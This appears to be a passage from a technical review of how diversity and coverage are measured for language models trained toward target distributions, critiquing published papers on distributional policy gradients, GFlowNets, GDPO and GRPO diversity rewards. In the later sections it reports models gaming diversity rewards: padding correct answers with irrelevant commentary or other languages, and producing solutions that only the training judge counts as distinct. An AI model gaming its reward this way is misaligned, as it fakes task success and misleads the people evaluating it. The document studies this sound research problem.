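Dymetman's example with five possible answers suggests that when the target is out of reach, a small β can favour a slight gain in correctness over variety. So the same low diversity score can come from a sampler that has correctly matched a narrow target or from one that has failed to reach a broad one.

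For developers who want a broader target, GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good texts to which the base model assigns low probability, just enough to make all texts above a quality threshold equally probable in the target. In the experiment with 1 and 2, models trained with this change learned to produce the two numbers about equally often in many runs. For longer texts, a mode that allows more wordings would get a larger share of the probability, because each good text is equally probable.

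Changing the penalty also changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if the objective penalises KL(a||q) instead of KL(q||a), the best distribution over texts the base model can produce is β·a(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This formula has no exponential, so the same rewards and the same β define a different p. Two research groups could therefore both train with "a KL penalty" and produce models with the same diversity score but different amounts of coverage.

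### Branching factor

Some researchers avoid the problems of small batches by measuring the model's probabilities directly. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is the effective number of choices that a model has for each next token. It is

B = exp( H/N )

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole outputs and N is their length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2, and a model that always wrote the same text would have a branching factor of 1.

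Yang and colleagues argue that the branching factor differs from diversity across samples, and they support this with two imaginary distributions over a single step. In the first, two near-synonyms have a probability of 1/2 each, and the text continues in nearly the same way after either one. The branching factor is 2, but the outputs are much alike. In the second, one token has a probability of 0.99, and another, with a probability of 0.01, leads to a completely different text. The branching factor is about 1.06, but Yang and colleagues say the diversity across samples is high, so the two measures rank the distributions in opposite orders.

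The second example is weak. Two independent draws from that distribution differ only 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, of the time, so if the two texts are at distance 1, the mean pairwise distance is 0.02. About 90% of batches of ten will not contain the rare text, and all ten outputs will then be identical. In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues also sample only from the most likely tokens, adding them until their total probability reaches 90%. The common token reaches that total alone, so the rare one could never appear.

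The claim about opposite rankings holds only in special cases. For mean pairwise distance, the second distribution scores higher than the first only if the texts with the near-synonyms are less than 0.04 apart. Self-BLEU averaged over pairs is at least 0.98 for the second distribution, because 98% of the pairs are identical. In the first distribution, half the pairs are identical. If its texts have 20 words and differ in one word near the middle, the other pairs have a BLEU of 0.86, so the average is 0.93. The first distribution then has the lower self-BLEU and so counts as more diverse, as it does by branching factor. With texts of 100 words the order is reversed, but both averages are above 0.98, so neither distribution looks diverse.

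Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each. The branching factor for that step is 2 whether the tokens are near-synonyms or lead to completely different texts, but mean pairwise distance is almost zero in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Yang and colleagues' measurements also support distinguishing the branching factor from diversity scores. They compared it with distinct-n across models and tasks and found no consistent relationship. The correlation was strongly positive in some cases, strongly negative in others, and absent in the rest.

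Yang and colleagues also write that two models can produce equally diverse samples while their distributions are infinitely far apart in KL divergence. The branching factor can miss this difference, contrary to their claim that it captures it, because, like the diversity scores, it depends on one distribution at a time. If each dinner suggestion were a single token, the branching factor would be 4 for both the target and the full-swap sampler that replaces lentil soup with chicken, although the KL divergence between them is infinite in both directions.

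## What published evaluations of aligned samplers show

Between 2020 and 2024, four groups of researchers trained language models to match a target distribution and published diversity scores for them. None of the groups claims coverage based on a diversity score alone. Two of them, Khalifa et al. and Go et al., also estimated how far each sampler was from its target, so we can check whether the scores track that distance. The other two, Hu et al. and Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (*GDPO*, 2024), compared an embedding score with a measure of quality. They claim a good balance between diversity and quality, which readers could easily mistake for a claim about coverage. All four groups used models with 117 million to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so their results are more useful as tests of the scores than as descriptions of today's systems.

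### Collapse onto a few sentences

Khalifa and colleagues applied 17 constraints, one at a time, to the smallest version of GPT-2. Some required the text to contain a particular word, such as "Paris", and others required a classifier to label the text, for example as "very positive". The target distribution is the base model restricted to texts that satisfy the constraint, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Its probabilities are known up to a constant, which is enough to estimate forward KL.

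"A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation" compares distributional policy gradients with three RL baselines. The first maximises the reward alone, the second maximises the probability of each text under the target, and the third uses a KL penalty. The paper measures diversity with distinct-n within each text and self-BLEU across texts. Distributional policy gradients had the lowest forward KL and the best diversity scores overall.

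The samples show why the two kinds of measurement agree here. Under the "very positive" constraint, all 10,000 texts from the second baseline were "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The baseline with a KL penalty produced the same sentence 4,418 times and another 3,560 times, so two sentences made up 80% of its output. Self-BLEU is very good at detecting this kind of failure. Distinct-1 within a text can't detect it, because the repeated sentence has ten different words and therefore scores 1.0.

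Maximising the reward alone produced texts that differed from one another, but many repeated words internally, as in "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality". Distinct-1 within a text shows this repetition more clearly.

The diversity scores therefore support the claim that the baselines failed. The evidence that the remaining method succeeded is its lower forward KL.

Khalifa and colleagues also suggest that divergence from the base model, KL(q||a), implicitly captures diversity, because a sampler that produces only a few distinct sentences is usually far from GPT-2. But a large divergence may only mean that the required word is rare. For these targets, KL(p||a) is −log of the share of GPT-2's texts that satisfy the constraint. It is about 5.0 for "US", which occurs in 0.7% of texts, and 9.7 for "amusing", which occurs in 0.006%. A sampler with perfect coverage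 would have these same values. Comparing methods on the same constraint avoids this problem.

The diversity scores and the KL estimates also come from slightly different samplers. Khalifa and colleagues drew texts from the model's full distribution for the KL estimates, but used nucleus sampling for the diversity scores. At each step, nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. If the discarded tokens held exactly 10% at every step, only 1.5% of 40-token texts drawn from the full distribution would contain none of them. The discarded share is often smaller in practice, but nucleus sampling still gives zero probability to many texts that the target can produce, so its forward KL is infinite. A low forward KL for the full model therefore doesn't guarantee coverage under nucleus sampling.

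### Comparisons between different base models

In an appendix, Khalifa and colleagues compare their method with two other ways of controlling sentiment. PPLM adjusts GPT-2's activations as it generates text, and CTRL is a separate, larger model that responds to labels such as a product rating. They scored 500 continuations from each method, generated from a few short openings. A higher distinct-1 and a lower self-BLEU count as more diverse. These are the results for positive sentiment.

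| Method | Positive texts | Distinct-1 within texts | Self-BLEU, up to five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 52% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| CTRL | 28% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| CTRL, lower temperature and repetition penalty | 78% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Distributional policy gradients | 56% | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The adjusted version of CTRL is the most diverse of the four systems by distinct-1 and the least diverse by self-BLEU, so reporting only one score could make it look like either the best or the worst. Its repetition penalty discourages reusing words within a text, while its lower temperature probably makes the texts more similar to one another.

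Khalifa and colleagues claim only that their method's diversity is comparable to the other two methods', and the figures support this. The figures could not support a claim about coverage, because CTRL has a different base model. Restricting CTRL to positive texts gives a different target distribution from restricting GPT-2 to positive texts, so even two perfect samplers would probably have different diversity scores.

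### Checking one proportion directly

Khalifa and colleagues also set targets for how often something should appear. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies, and about 7% of the biographies it then wrote were about women. Their target was the distribution closest to this model's in which half the biographies are about women. After training toward that target, about 37% were.

In another experiment they set targets for four groups of professions at once.

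| Profession | Before training | Requested | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

These frequencies are direct evidence of coverage for the groups counted. Training greatly increased the share of scientists, but only to half the requested level. A diversity score for the same biographies could not have shown that shortfall.

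The target that the sampler was trained to match only approximates the requested percentages. Khalifa and colleagues adjusted the target's parameters until the squared error in its estimated proportions was below 0.01. For the single constraint on gender, the target's share of women could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the sampler fell short of that share by somewhere between 3 and 23 percentage points. The counts also don't show whether the sampler's biographies of women covered the same range of lives as the target's.

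### Where diversity and divergence disagree

Go and colleagues extended distributional policy gradients so that the method can minimise forward KL, reverse KL, total variation or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. They measured the trained models by all four divergences wherever these were finite. Of the four papers, theirs is therefore the best for testing whether diversity scores rank samplers in the same order as distance from the target.

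In one task, the reward is log φ(x), where φ(x) is a classifier's probability that the text x is positive. With β = 0.1, the target is proportional to a(x)·φ(x)¹⁰. In a second task, the text must contain a given word, such as "restaurant" or "amusing", and the results are averages over four words.

| Divergence minimised | Self-BLEU, sentiment | Entropy, sentiment | Self-BLEU, required word | Texts with the required word |
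|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.62 | 159 | 0.66 | 45% |
| Total variation | 0.65 | 158 | 0.67 | 60% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.64 | 158 | 0.67 | 66% |
| Reverse KL | 0.70 | 151 | 0.66 | 60% |

On the sentiment task, the model trained with reverse KL had the highest self-BLEU and the lowest entropy. It reached by far the lowest reverse KL but failed to reduce the other three divergences. Go and colleagues conclude that it captured only a subset of the target distribution, which they call mode collapse.

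The self-BLEU of 0.70 would not justify that conclusion alone, because this target strongly favours positive texts, so a perfect sampler might also have a high self-BLEU. The conclusion is reasonable because Go and colleagues also have the divergences to support it. Distinct-1, which they compute within single texts, barely distinguished this model (0.87) from the other three (0.88).

Even on this task, the model with the best diversity score was not the best match to the target distribution. Training with forward KL gave the lowest self-BLEU, but Jensen–Shannon divergence did best overall across the four divergences. The gap in self-BLEU is only 0.02, so the disagreement between the two measures is mild.

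On the required-word task, training with forward KL produced the worst match to the target distribution by every divergence measured, including forward KL itself. Yet that model's self-BLEU (0.66) and distinct-1 (0.96) both tied for the best in the table. Go and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity among the four models. A reader who saw only the diversity scores would think that the choice of divergence made no difference.

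A likely reason is that fewer than half of this model's texts contain the required word. The rest may be ordinary GPT-2 text, which is varied but irrelevant. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem in one comparison by discarding every text that failed its constraint before plotting how often each method used different words. They kept 4,000 passing texts for each constraint. The plots describe variety among acceptable texts, so failed texts can't make a method look more diverse. They still don't show whether the acceptable texts appear in the right proportions.

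Forward KL penalises failures. If the target excludes every text without the word, forward KL is at least −log of the sampler's pass rate, which is 0.80 for a pass rate of 45% and 0.42 for 66%.

Go and colleagues attribute the poor result to noise. Training with forward KL can give very large weights to sampled texts that the target favours but the current model rarely writes, so a few of them can dominate an update. Larger batches reduced the noise, but the forward KL version still did worse than the others. An objective that penalises missing modes therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model covers them.

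A higher pass rate can also mean a worse match to the target. The required-word task has a version with a reward-tilted target, where the reward is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise. If β is 0.1, as in the sentiment task, only about 57% of texts from this target contain "amusing", because the word is so rare in the base model. A sampler that always used the word would therefore use it too often.

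Go and colleagues plot alignment against diversity, which they measure elsewhere by entropy. Forward KL consistently gives high diversity and low alignment, reverse KL gives the opposite, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is among the best trade-offs in every task plotted. The plot is useful to someone who wants as much of both as possible, but for coverage the aim is to match the target's own alignment and diversity. If training has barely changed a varied base model, the resulting model will look diverse for that reason alone.

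Low diversity can also be temporary. Go and colleagues took a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2, which was possible because the two models have the same architecture. Training with reverse KL sharply reduced the entropy at first, but the model later recovered and converged to the target. A diversity score taken early in training would have been misleading about the outcome. The model may not recover in this way when it can't match the target exactly, as was probably the case in the other tasks.

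### How hard it is to satisfy a simple constraint

Khalifa and colleagues investigated why their trained models often failed to produce the required word. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2 and kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing". They held out 500 of these for validation and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest with ordinary supervised training.

The texts Khalifa and colleagues kept are exact samples from the target, so the expected loss on held-out texts equals forward KL plus a constant. The model with the lowest validation loss should therefore have the lowest forward KL, but only 56% of its texts contained "amazing". Further training raised that percentage but also the validation loss, which they interpret as memorisation of the training texts.

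So a method that gets the word into nearly every text may do so by losing coverage. The pass rate would then improve, and within-text distinct-n may not change if the memorised texts are well written. Self-BLEU would probably reveal the problem if there were only 40 to 50 memorised texts, but with a few thousand, a modest batch might contain hardly any duplicates.

### Embedding distance and likelihood

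Hu and colleagues used GFlowNet fine-tuning to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to continue a prompt with one likely sentence. Their target is proportional to a(x)^(1/T), where a(x) is the base model's probability of sentence x and the temperature T is below 1. At T = 0.5, a sentence ten times as likely as another under the base model becomes a hundred times as likely under the target. The usual temperature setting adjusts each token separately, which gives a different distribution over sentences.

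For each prompt, they drew eight sentences and reported the mean pairwise distance between embeddings and the highest likelihood the base model gave any of them. They compared their model with ordinary sampling, nucleus sampling and several kinds of beam search, which keeps a few promising partial sentences and extends them in parallel.

At low temperatures, GFlowNet fine-tuning found sentences with higher likelihood than diverse beam search, the strongest of these baselines. With five times as many beams, diverse beam search reached a similar likelihood but had noticeably lower embedding diversity. These results support Hu and colleagues' claim of a better trade-off between fidelity and diversity for this task.

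The results don't show that the model matches its target. A correct sampler should become less diverse as T falls, so showing a match would require comparing the model's diversity score with the target's.

Taking the maximum likelihood over eight sentences adds to the problem. Suppose a procedure returns the best sentence from a beam search along with seven ordinary samples from the base model. Its maximum likelihood would be at least that of beam search, and its mean pairwise distance would be close to that of ordinary sampling. It would score very well on both measures, although seven of its eight sentences would ignore the target. The average likelihood would reveal this, but even a correct average would not show whether different sentences appear in the right proportions.

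Hu and colleagues have much stronger evidence from their simpler experiment with random integers, where the target is uniform. GFlowNet fine-tuning reduced the KL divergence between the model and the target from 3.37 to 0.0000975. If this is reverse KL, the original model was as concentrated as one choosing evenly among three or four integers.

The trained model's divergence is about as low as anyone could measure. The paper plots 512,000 sampled integers, and even a perfectly uniform sampler would show a divergence of about 100/(2 × 512,000), or 0.0000977, on average from random variation alone. If the reported divergence was calculated from those samples, the trained model is indistinguishable from its target. This shows that the method can achieve coverage when there are 101 possible outputs. It is weaker evidence about sentences, because there are far more possible outputs and most never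 appear in training.

Hu and colleagues discuss modes most directly in their arithmetic experiment. The model writes out steps, using a calculator that handles two numbers at a time, and then gives an answer. On problems with three numbers, GFlowNet fine-tuning reached 95% accuracy, compared with 72% for supervised training and 31% for PPO, a common RL algorithm. On problems with five numbers, longer than any in training, accuracy was 41%, 13% and 6%, respectively. Hu and colleagues attribute the advantage over PPO to their method matching the whole distribution and avoiding collapse to one mode.

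That may be right, but accuracy can't establish it, because a model could be 100% accurate while producing only one of the valid sequences of steps for each problem. PPO's texts had high rewards but did not use the calculator correctly, so its low accuracy shows that it settled on bad outputs. That result doesn't show whether the GFlowNet-trained model produces all the good outputs.

### Embedding distance and win rate

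Kwon and colleagues applied GFlowNet training to human preference data, which are pairs of responses with the better one labeled. They trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on dialogue and on summaries of forum posts. They mainly compared their method with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on such pairs without a separate reward model.

They used GPT-4 to compare each response with a reference answer and reported the win rate. They measured what they call semantic diversity as the average cosine distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings, apparently multiplied by 100. The dialogue results include DPO at three temperatures.

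| Method | Temperature | Win rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0 | 51.8 ± 1.9 | 35.3 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 46.7 ± 1.8 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 20.6 ± 13.2 | 50.8 |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 43.7 ± 9.0 | 69.0 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that GDPO produces far more diverse responses that are still relatively well aligned, and that raising DPO's temperature does not achieve the same result. They acknowledge that GDPO's win rate varies more and that it does worse on summaries. They criticise other methods for settling on local modes but don't present GDPO's diversity score of 69.0 as a measure of how many modes it covers.

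The DPO rows are a good reason to be cautious about that number. Between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5, diversity rises by 15.5 points while the win rate falls by more than half. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop to degenerate text at high temperatures. That text probably also accounts for some of the extra distance between responses.

A simple calculation shows how far bad responses could account for GDPO's score. Suppose 31% of its responses were off-topic and each was at distance 1 from every other response. Suppose the remaining 69% were exactly as diverse as DPO's at temperature 1.0. Two random responses would both be on topic 0.69², or about 48%, of the time, so the average distance would be

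0.48 × 0.353 + 0.52 × 1 = 0.69

which is GDPO's reported diversity. If the off-topic responses always lost and the others won as often as DPO's, the win rate would be about 36%. That is lower than the reported 43.7%, but within the stated uncertainty of nine points.

GDPO may not have written so many bad responses, but the two averages are compatible with either a real gain in variety among the good responses or no gain. Recomputing the distance using only responses that beat the reference would help tell which is true. The comparison should use the same number of passing responses for each prompt, because a method with a low pass rate would otherwise contribute mostly prompts that are easy to answer well.

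Even with such a filter, the comparison would not measure coverage, because the two methods have different targets. DPO targets a reward-tilted distribution, while GDPO defines its own reward from the preference label and a reference model's probabilities. The printed formula for that reward uses the reference model's probability for the latest token alone, not for the whole response so far. Under this formula, a response with improbable early tokens would get as much weight as a fluent one with the same ending, so GDPO's target would be far broader than DPO's. If training followed the printed formula, GDPO could match its own target well and have a very high diversity score, yet still sample poorly from DPO's target.

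## What happens when models are trained to raise the scores

In 2025, several research teams added diversity scores to the rewards they used in reinforcement learning, to stop the training from narrowing their models' answers. Most of their methods build on GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. With a diversity score added, answers get a higher reward if they differ from the rest of their group.

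### Why rewording is the easy gain

Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 95% of the time and by another 5%. About two-thirds of its groups of eight answers will contain only the first method. If the diversity reward depends on wording, the answers in such a group still receive different rewards, and training makes the unusually worded ones more likely. A reward that depended only on the method would be the same for all eight. Using the second method can raise an answer's reward in the remaining third of groups, but rewording can raise it in every group and is less likely than a new method to make a correct answer wrong.

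Even a reward that measured meaning perfectly would train the model toward a distribution different from the target. In the rainy-Sunday example, rewarding mean pairwise distance would push the model toward suggesting all four good activities equally often, rather than in the target's uneven proportions.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVER, a method that adds a diversity bonus to the reward for a correct answer, and presents a theorem that the same policies are optimal with and without the bonus. But by the paper's own formula, the bonus for a complete answer is proportional to its diversity score. A model that always repeats one correct answer is optimal if only correctness counts, but not if a more varied set of correct answers earns more. The theorem therefore can't hold for the reward the paper uses. The standard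 result about such bonuses requires them to cancel out by the end of the answer, which DIVER's bonus doesn't do.

### A reward for new four-word sequences

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that multiplies a quality reward by a diversity reward. A trained classifier predicts which answers in a group mean the same thing, and an answer's diversity reward is higher when a larger share of the other answers differ from it in meaning. To test whether a simpler diversity reward would be enough, the researchers replaced the classifier-based reward with the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group.

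The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 user prompts. The two quality columns in the table show win rates against other models' answers, and the meanings column shows the average number of semantically different answers per prompt on the NoveltyBench benchmark.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | Creative writing | Different meanings | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
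| Quality only | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 | 94.1% |
| Quality × new four-word sequences | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Quality × classifier | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

The four-word reward keeps quality high but recovers less than half of the semantic diversity that training on quality alone removed. It is still better than no diversity reward, which fits the earlier finding that n-gram scores carry some information about content.

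All three models in the table were trained without the GRPO step that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With that step included, the numbers of different meanings are 2.08, 2.79 and 3.35. The models rank in the same order, but the classifier's lead over the four-word reward shrinks from 1.90 to 0.56, so the size of that lead depends heavily on whether the step is included.

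The benchmark also favours the classifier reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier on human labels from NoveltyBench itself, and the benchmark uses a similar classifier to count meanings. Each classifier is right a little under 80% of the time, and the two may make the same errors. This probably inflates the 5.49, but it doesn't explain why the model trained with the four-word reward falls so far below the original model.

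Anyone who measured only distinct-4 would have missed the loss, because the score rose slightly while training on quality alone reduced the number of meanings by more than half. With ordinary GRPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, distinct-4 rose from 91.7% to 94.6% as the number of meanings fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

The classifier reward may also encourage padding. In one prompt, the user asks for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and says they don't need the reasoning. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it named three different shops across four answers and gave a paragraph of reasons in each answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues count the two answers that recommend Bellroy as meaningfully different because the reasons differ. Someone checking whether the model covers the range of shops would count them as one mode.

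### Comments after the answer

In mathematics, the four-word reward led to more obvious exploitation. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged its results over four competition benchmarks. Pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, and pass@128 is the share it solves at least once in 128 attempts.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
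| None (before training) | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × new four-word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × classifier | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The model often raised its diversity reward by writing in another language or by commenting on the problem's difficulty. In one example, it gave the final answer, 8, then added sections on the tough parts, the lessons learned and a difficulty rating, along with speculation about a four-dimensional version of the problem.

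If half of a solution's 200 four-word sequences also occur in other solutions, its diversity reward is 0.50. Adding 100 sequences of unrelated chat that no other solution contains raises the reward to 200/300, or 0.67. Multiplying the reward by correctness doesn't discourage the chat, because the answer is still correct.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) saw the same thing with an embedding reward in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. When they rewarded only a correct final answer plus diversity, the model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text. They switched to a reward model that rates the whole response, and acknowledge that this limits their method in reasoning tasks where developers usually check only the answer.

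Some newer methods penalise such tricks directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards an answer for its distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, but only if the answer passes a quality threshold, and subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and formatting faults. These rules would catch much of the padding, but not a fluent paraphrase of the same solution.

### Two cities or eleven

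DQO, a method from Chen and colleagues, rewards the logarithm of the determinant of the embeddings' similarity matrix. The determinant is the squared volume that the embeddings span, so it is zero if two answers have identical embeddings and largest if all the embeddings are at right angles. To compare DQO with mean pairwise distance, the researchers trained models to recommend a city to visit and drew 100 answers from each.

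| Reward | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others 1 each |

Chen and colleagues explain the second row by noting that two widely separated clusters can have a high mean pairwise distance. This is probably only part of the explanation. New Orleans and Asheville are both in the southern United States, so an encoder is unlikely to place them at opposite extremes. Unless the two clusters point in nearly opposite directions, spreading the answers over more cities would raise the score further. Training may have stopped before the model learned to do this.

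The determinant produced the most variety, but the counts can't show which model has the best coverage. Tokyo went from 97 answers in the first row to none in the second and one in the third. This drop could be a correction or a new fault, depending on how often the target recommends Tokyo, which nobody measured.

A stronger diversity reward can also make the answers much worse. DQO adds a multiple of the identity matrix before taking the determinant, which limits the penalty for near-duplicates. When Chen and colleagues reduced that multiple from 1 to 0.1 on an instruction-following task, distinct-4 rose from 0.69 to 0.96 and one minus self-BLEU rose from 0.46 to 0.79, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. With the multiple at 1, DQO improved both diversity and quality over ordinary RL on this task.

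### Counting the methods

Lee and colleagues, whose tests of the metrics on mathematical solutions appear above, checked whether diversity rewards increase the number of solution methods. Their measure, Cov@16, is the expected number of different methods among 16 correct answers to a problem. They draw 64 answers, keep the M correct ones, and have GPT-5.2 group these by method. If group i contains n_i answers, then

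Cov@16 = Σ_i [ 1 − C(M − n_i, 16) / C(M, 16) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the probability that a random selection of 16 includes at least one answer from that group. If all 64 answers are correct, with 60 using one method and four using another, the terms are 1 and 0.69, so Cov@16 is 1.69. An even split gives almost exactly 2, and so does a split of 48 to 16, so the measure is good at detecting rare methods but poor at comparing common ones.

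Cov@16 has an unusually direct connection to the target. A pass/fail target keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers, so a sampler that matched the target would have the same Cov@16 as the base model. A clear drop therefore means the sampler doesn't match. An equal Cov@16 doesn't prove that it does, because two samplers could use the same number of methods but different ones.

The researchers trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for 100 steps. They measured accuracy on olympiad problems and Cov@16 on problems with at least three workable methods. One of the two DIVER versions rewards low word overlap with the other answers, and the second rewards equations that no other answer contains.

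| Training | Accuracy, 3B | Cov@16, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Cov@16, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.302 | 19.1% | 1.956 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 27.8% | 1.786 | 37.1% | 1.761 |
| DQO, embeddings | 26.5% | 1.853 | 31.9% | 1.508 |
| DIVER, text | 28.2% | 1.519 | 38.4% | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 1.884 | 39.4% | 1.573 |

Every trained model uses fewer methods than its base model. For the larger model, all three diversity rewards do worse than rewarding correctness alone.

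The drop from the base model is much better established than the ranking of the rewards. When Lee and colleagues repeated the 3B training with three random seeds, every method's average stayed at least four standard deviations below the base model, but the ranges for the diversity methods overlapped with GRPO's. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge moved the equation reward from first to last among the trained 3B models. If the 7B runs vary as much as the 3B ones, each gap below GRPO is only one to two standard deviations. The safest conclusion is that the diversity rewards failed to preserve the range of methods. The evidence is too weak to conclude that they narrowed it more than ordinary RL does.

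DIVER raised the scores it trained on. Lee and colleagues split the gain in textual diversity into three parts: same-method pairs moving further apart, different-method pairs moving further apart, and a change in the mix of pairs. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the gain came from same-method pairs, so most of it came from writing the same solutions differently. This is less damning than it may seem, because most pairs use the same method when Cov@16 is about 1.5. If rewording moved all pairs apart equally and 80% of them used the same method, those pairs would supply 80% of the gain.

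Diversity rewards may still improve accuracy. The equation reward gave the highest accuracy for both model sizes, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues report that DIVER solved more problems than their baselines with one attempt and with several. Their largest gain, with 32 attempts on a 2025 competition, was 6.7 percentage points, or two of the 30 problems. More varied wording during training may help a model find correct answers, but higher accuracy doesn't show that the model uses more methods.

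### Rewarding a judge's count of methods

If wording is the problem, a natural solution is to reward the number of methods directly. Lee and colleagues tried this with the 3B model, using a smaller Qwen judge during training because GPT-5.2 would have cost too much. The judge groups the correct answers by method, and in the main version each answer in a group of n earns a bonus of 1/√n. Eight correct answers therefore earn a total bonus of 2.8 if they all use the same method and 4.0 if they split evenly between two.

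| Training | Cov@16, training judge | Cov@16, independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Judge's count | 1.657 | 1.426 |

The Qwen judge used in training measured an 18% drop in diversity from the base model, while GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, measured a 38% drop. Two other bonus formulas gave similar results, and GPT-5.2 again found fewer methods than it did after ordinary GRPO. GPT-5.2 found more methods than the Qwen judge did for the base and GRPO models, but fewer for all three models trained on the Qwen judge's count.

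Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge considers different. The reversal supports this, though they tested just one model size. The reward was not very successful even by its own measure, because the training judge's count never rose above the base model's. A judge that groups solutions well enough for evaluation can therefore be a poor reward, because training leads the model to find the cases the judge gets wrong and produce more of them.

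### Story arcs and openings

For stories, even deciding which differences count is harder. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) argues that word-based rewards mostly capture surface variation, while embedding distances merge separate creative dimensions into one number. A set of stories could score well because their characters, settings and vocabulary differ, even though every story opens with a description of the weather and moves from sadness to hope.

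*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines two such patterns, the emotional arc of a story and the type of opening. It reports that both become less varied even when developers use training methods meant to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that the preference data implicitly favour certain patterns, and that training exploits and amplifies this preference.

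This is evidence that a diversity-preserving method can miss patterns a reader would care about. It doesn't necessarily show poor coverage, because a reward model that gives hopeful endings higher scores also makes them more common in the target distribution.

### Scores used only for evaluation

When a score plays no part in the reward, adding comments after an answer doesn't increase the model's reward, so a high distinct-n is less likely to come from such tricks. But researchers still choose among methods, settings and checkpoints, and if they choose by the score, they favour whatever raises it.

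Suppose a group tries ten variants of a method and reports the one with the highest diversity score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average variant. If the correlation between the score and real variety of content is 0.3 across the variants, the winner's content is expected to be only about 0.5 standard deviations more varied than average. Most of the apparent improvement comes from wording, length or chance.

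Chen and colleagues compared four methods on school-level mathematics problems. The method that gives extra reward to unlikely answers had by far the highest distinct-4, at 0.86 compared with 0.32 for ordinary GRPO, but it solved fewer of the problems within ten attempts (80.4% compared with 87.9%).

Using one score to choose a method and another to report its diversity helps only if the two have different weaknesses. Distinct-n and self-BLEU both improve when answers contain unrelated padding, and embedding distance can too, so agreement among them is weak evidence of diversity. In the judge experiment, the problem was visible in the independent judge's scores because that judge did not share all of the training judge's errors.

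## Which measurements bear on coverage

A measurement can provide evidence about coverage only if it includes information about the target distribution. That information can be the target's probabilities, samples from the target, or a judgement about which answers are valid.

### Estimating forward KL

Anyone who has the base model and the reward can compute P(x) = a(x)·exp(r(x)/β) for any text. This is the target's probability apart from the constant Z, so p(x) = P(x)/Z. Sampling from p is hard, but importance weighting gets around this by drawing texts from another distribution g and giving more weight to texts that are likelier under the target than under g. For n draws from g:

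```
w_i      = P(x_i) / g(x_i)
Z        ≈ (1/n) · Σ w_i
KL(p||q) ≈ Σ w_i · log( P(x_i)/q(x_i) ) / Σ w_i  −  log Z
```

The parts of this estimate come from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024). The estimate requires the sampler's probability q(x) for each text, which is unavailable for many commercial models.

The easiest choice for g is the sampler itself, because its texts already exist, but this can hide a missing mode. Suppose a mode holds 25% of the target and the sampler produces it only once in 100,000 texts, but produces all other texts in the same relative proportions as the target. The true forward KL is 2.3. About 99% of batches of 1,000 texts contain nothing from that mode. In those batches all the weights are equal, so the estimated forward KL is 0, the value for a perfect match. If a batch contains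 one text from the mode, that text's weight is about 33,000 times that of any other, and the estimate jumps to 6.6.

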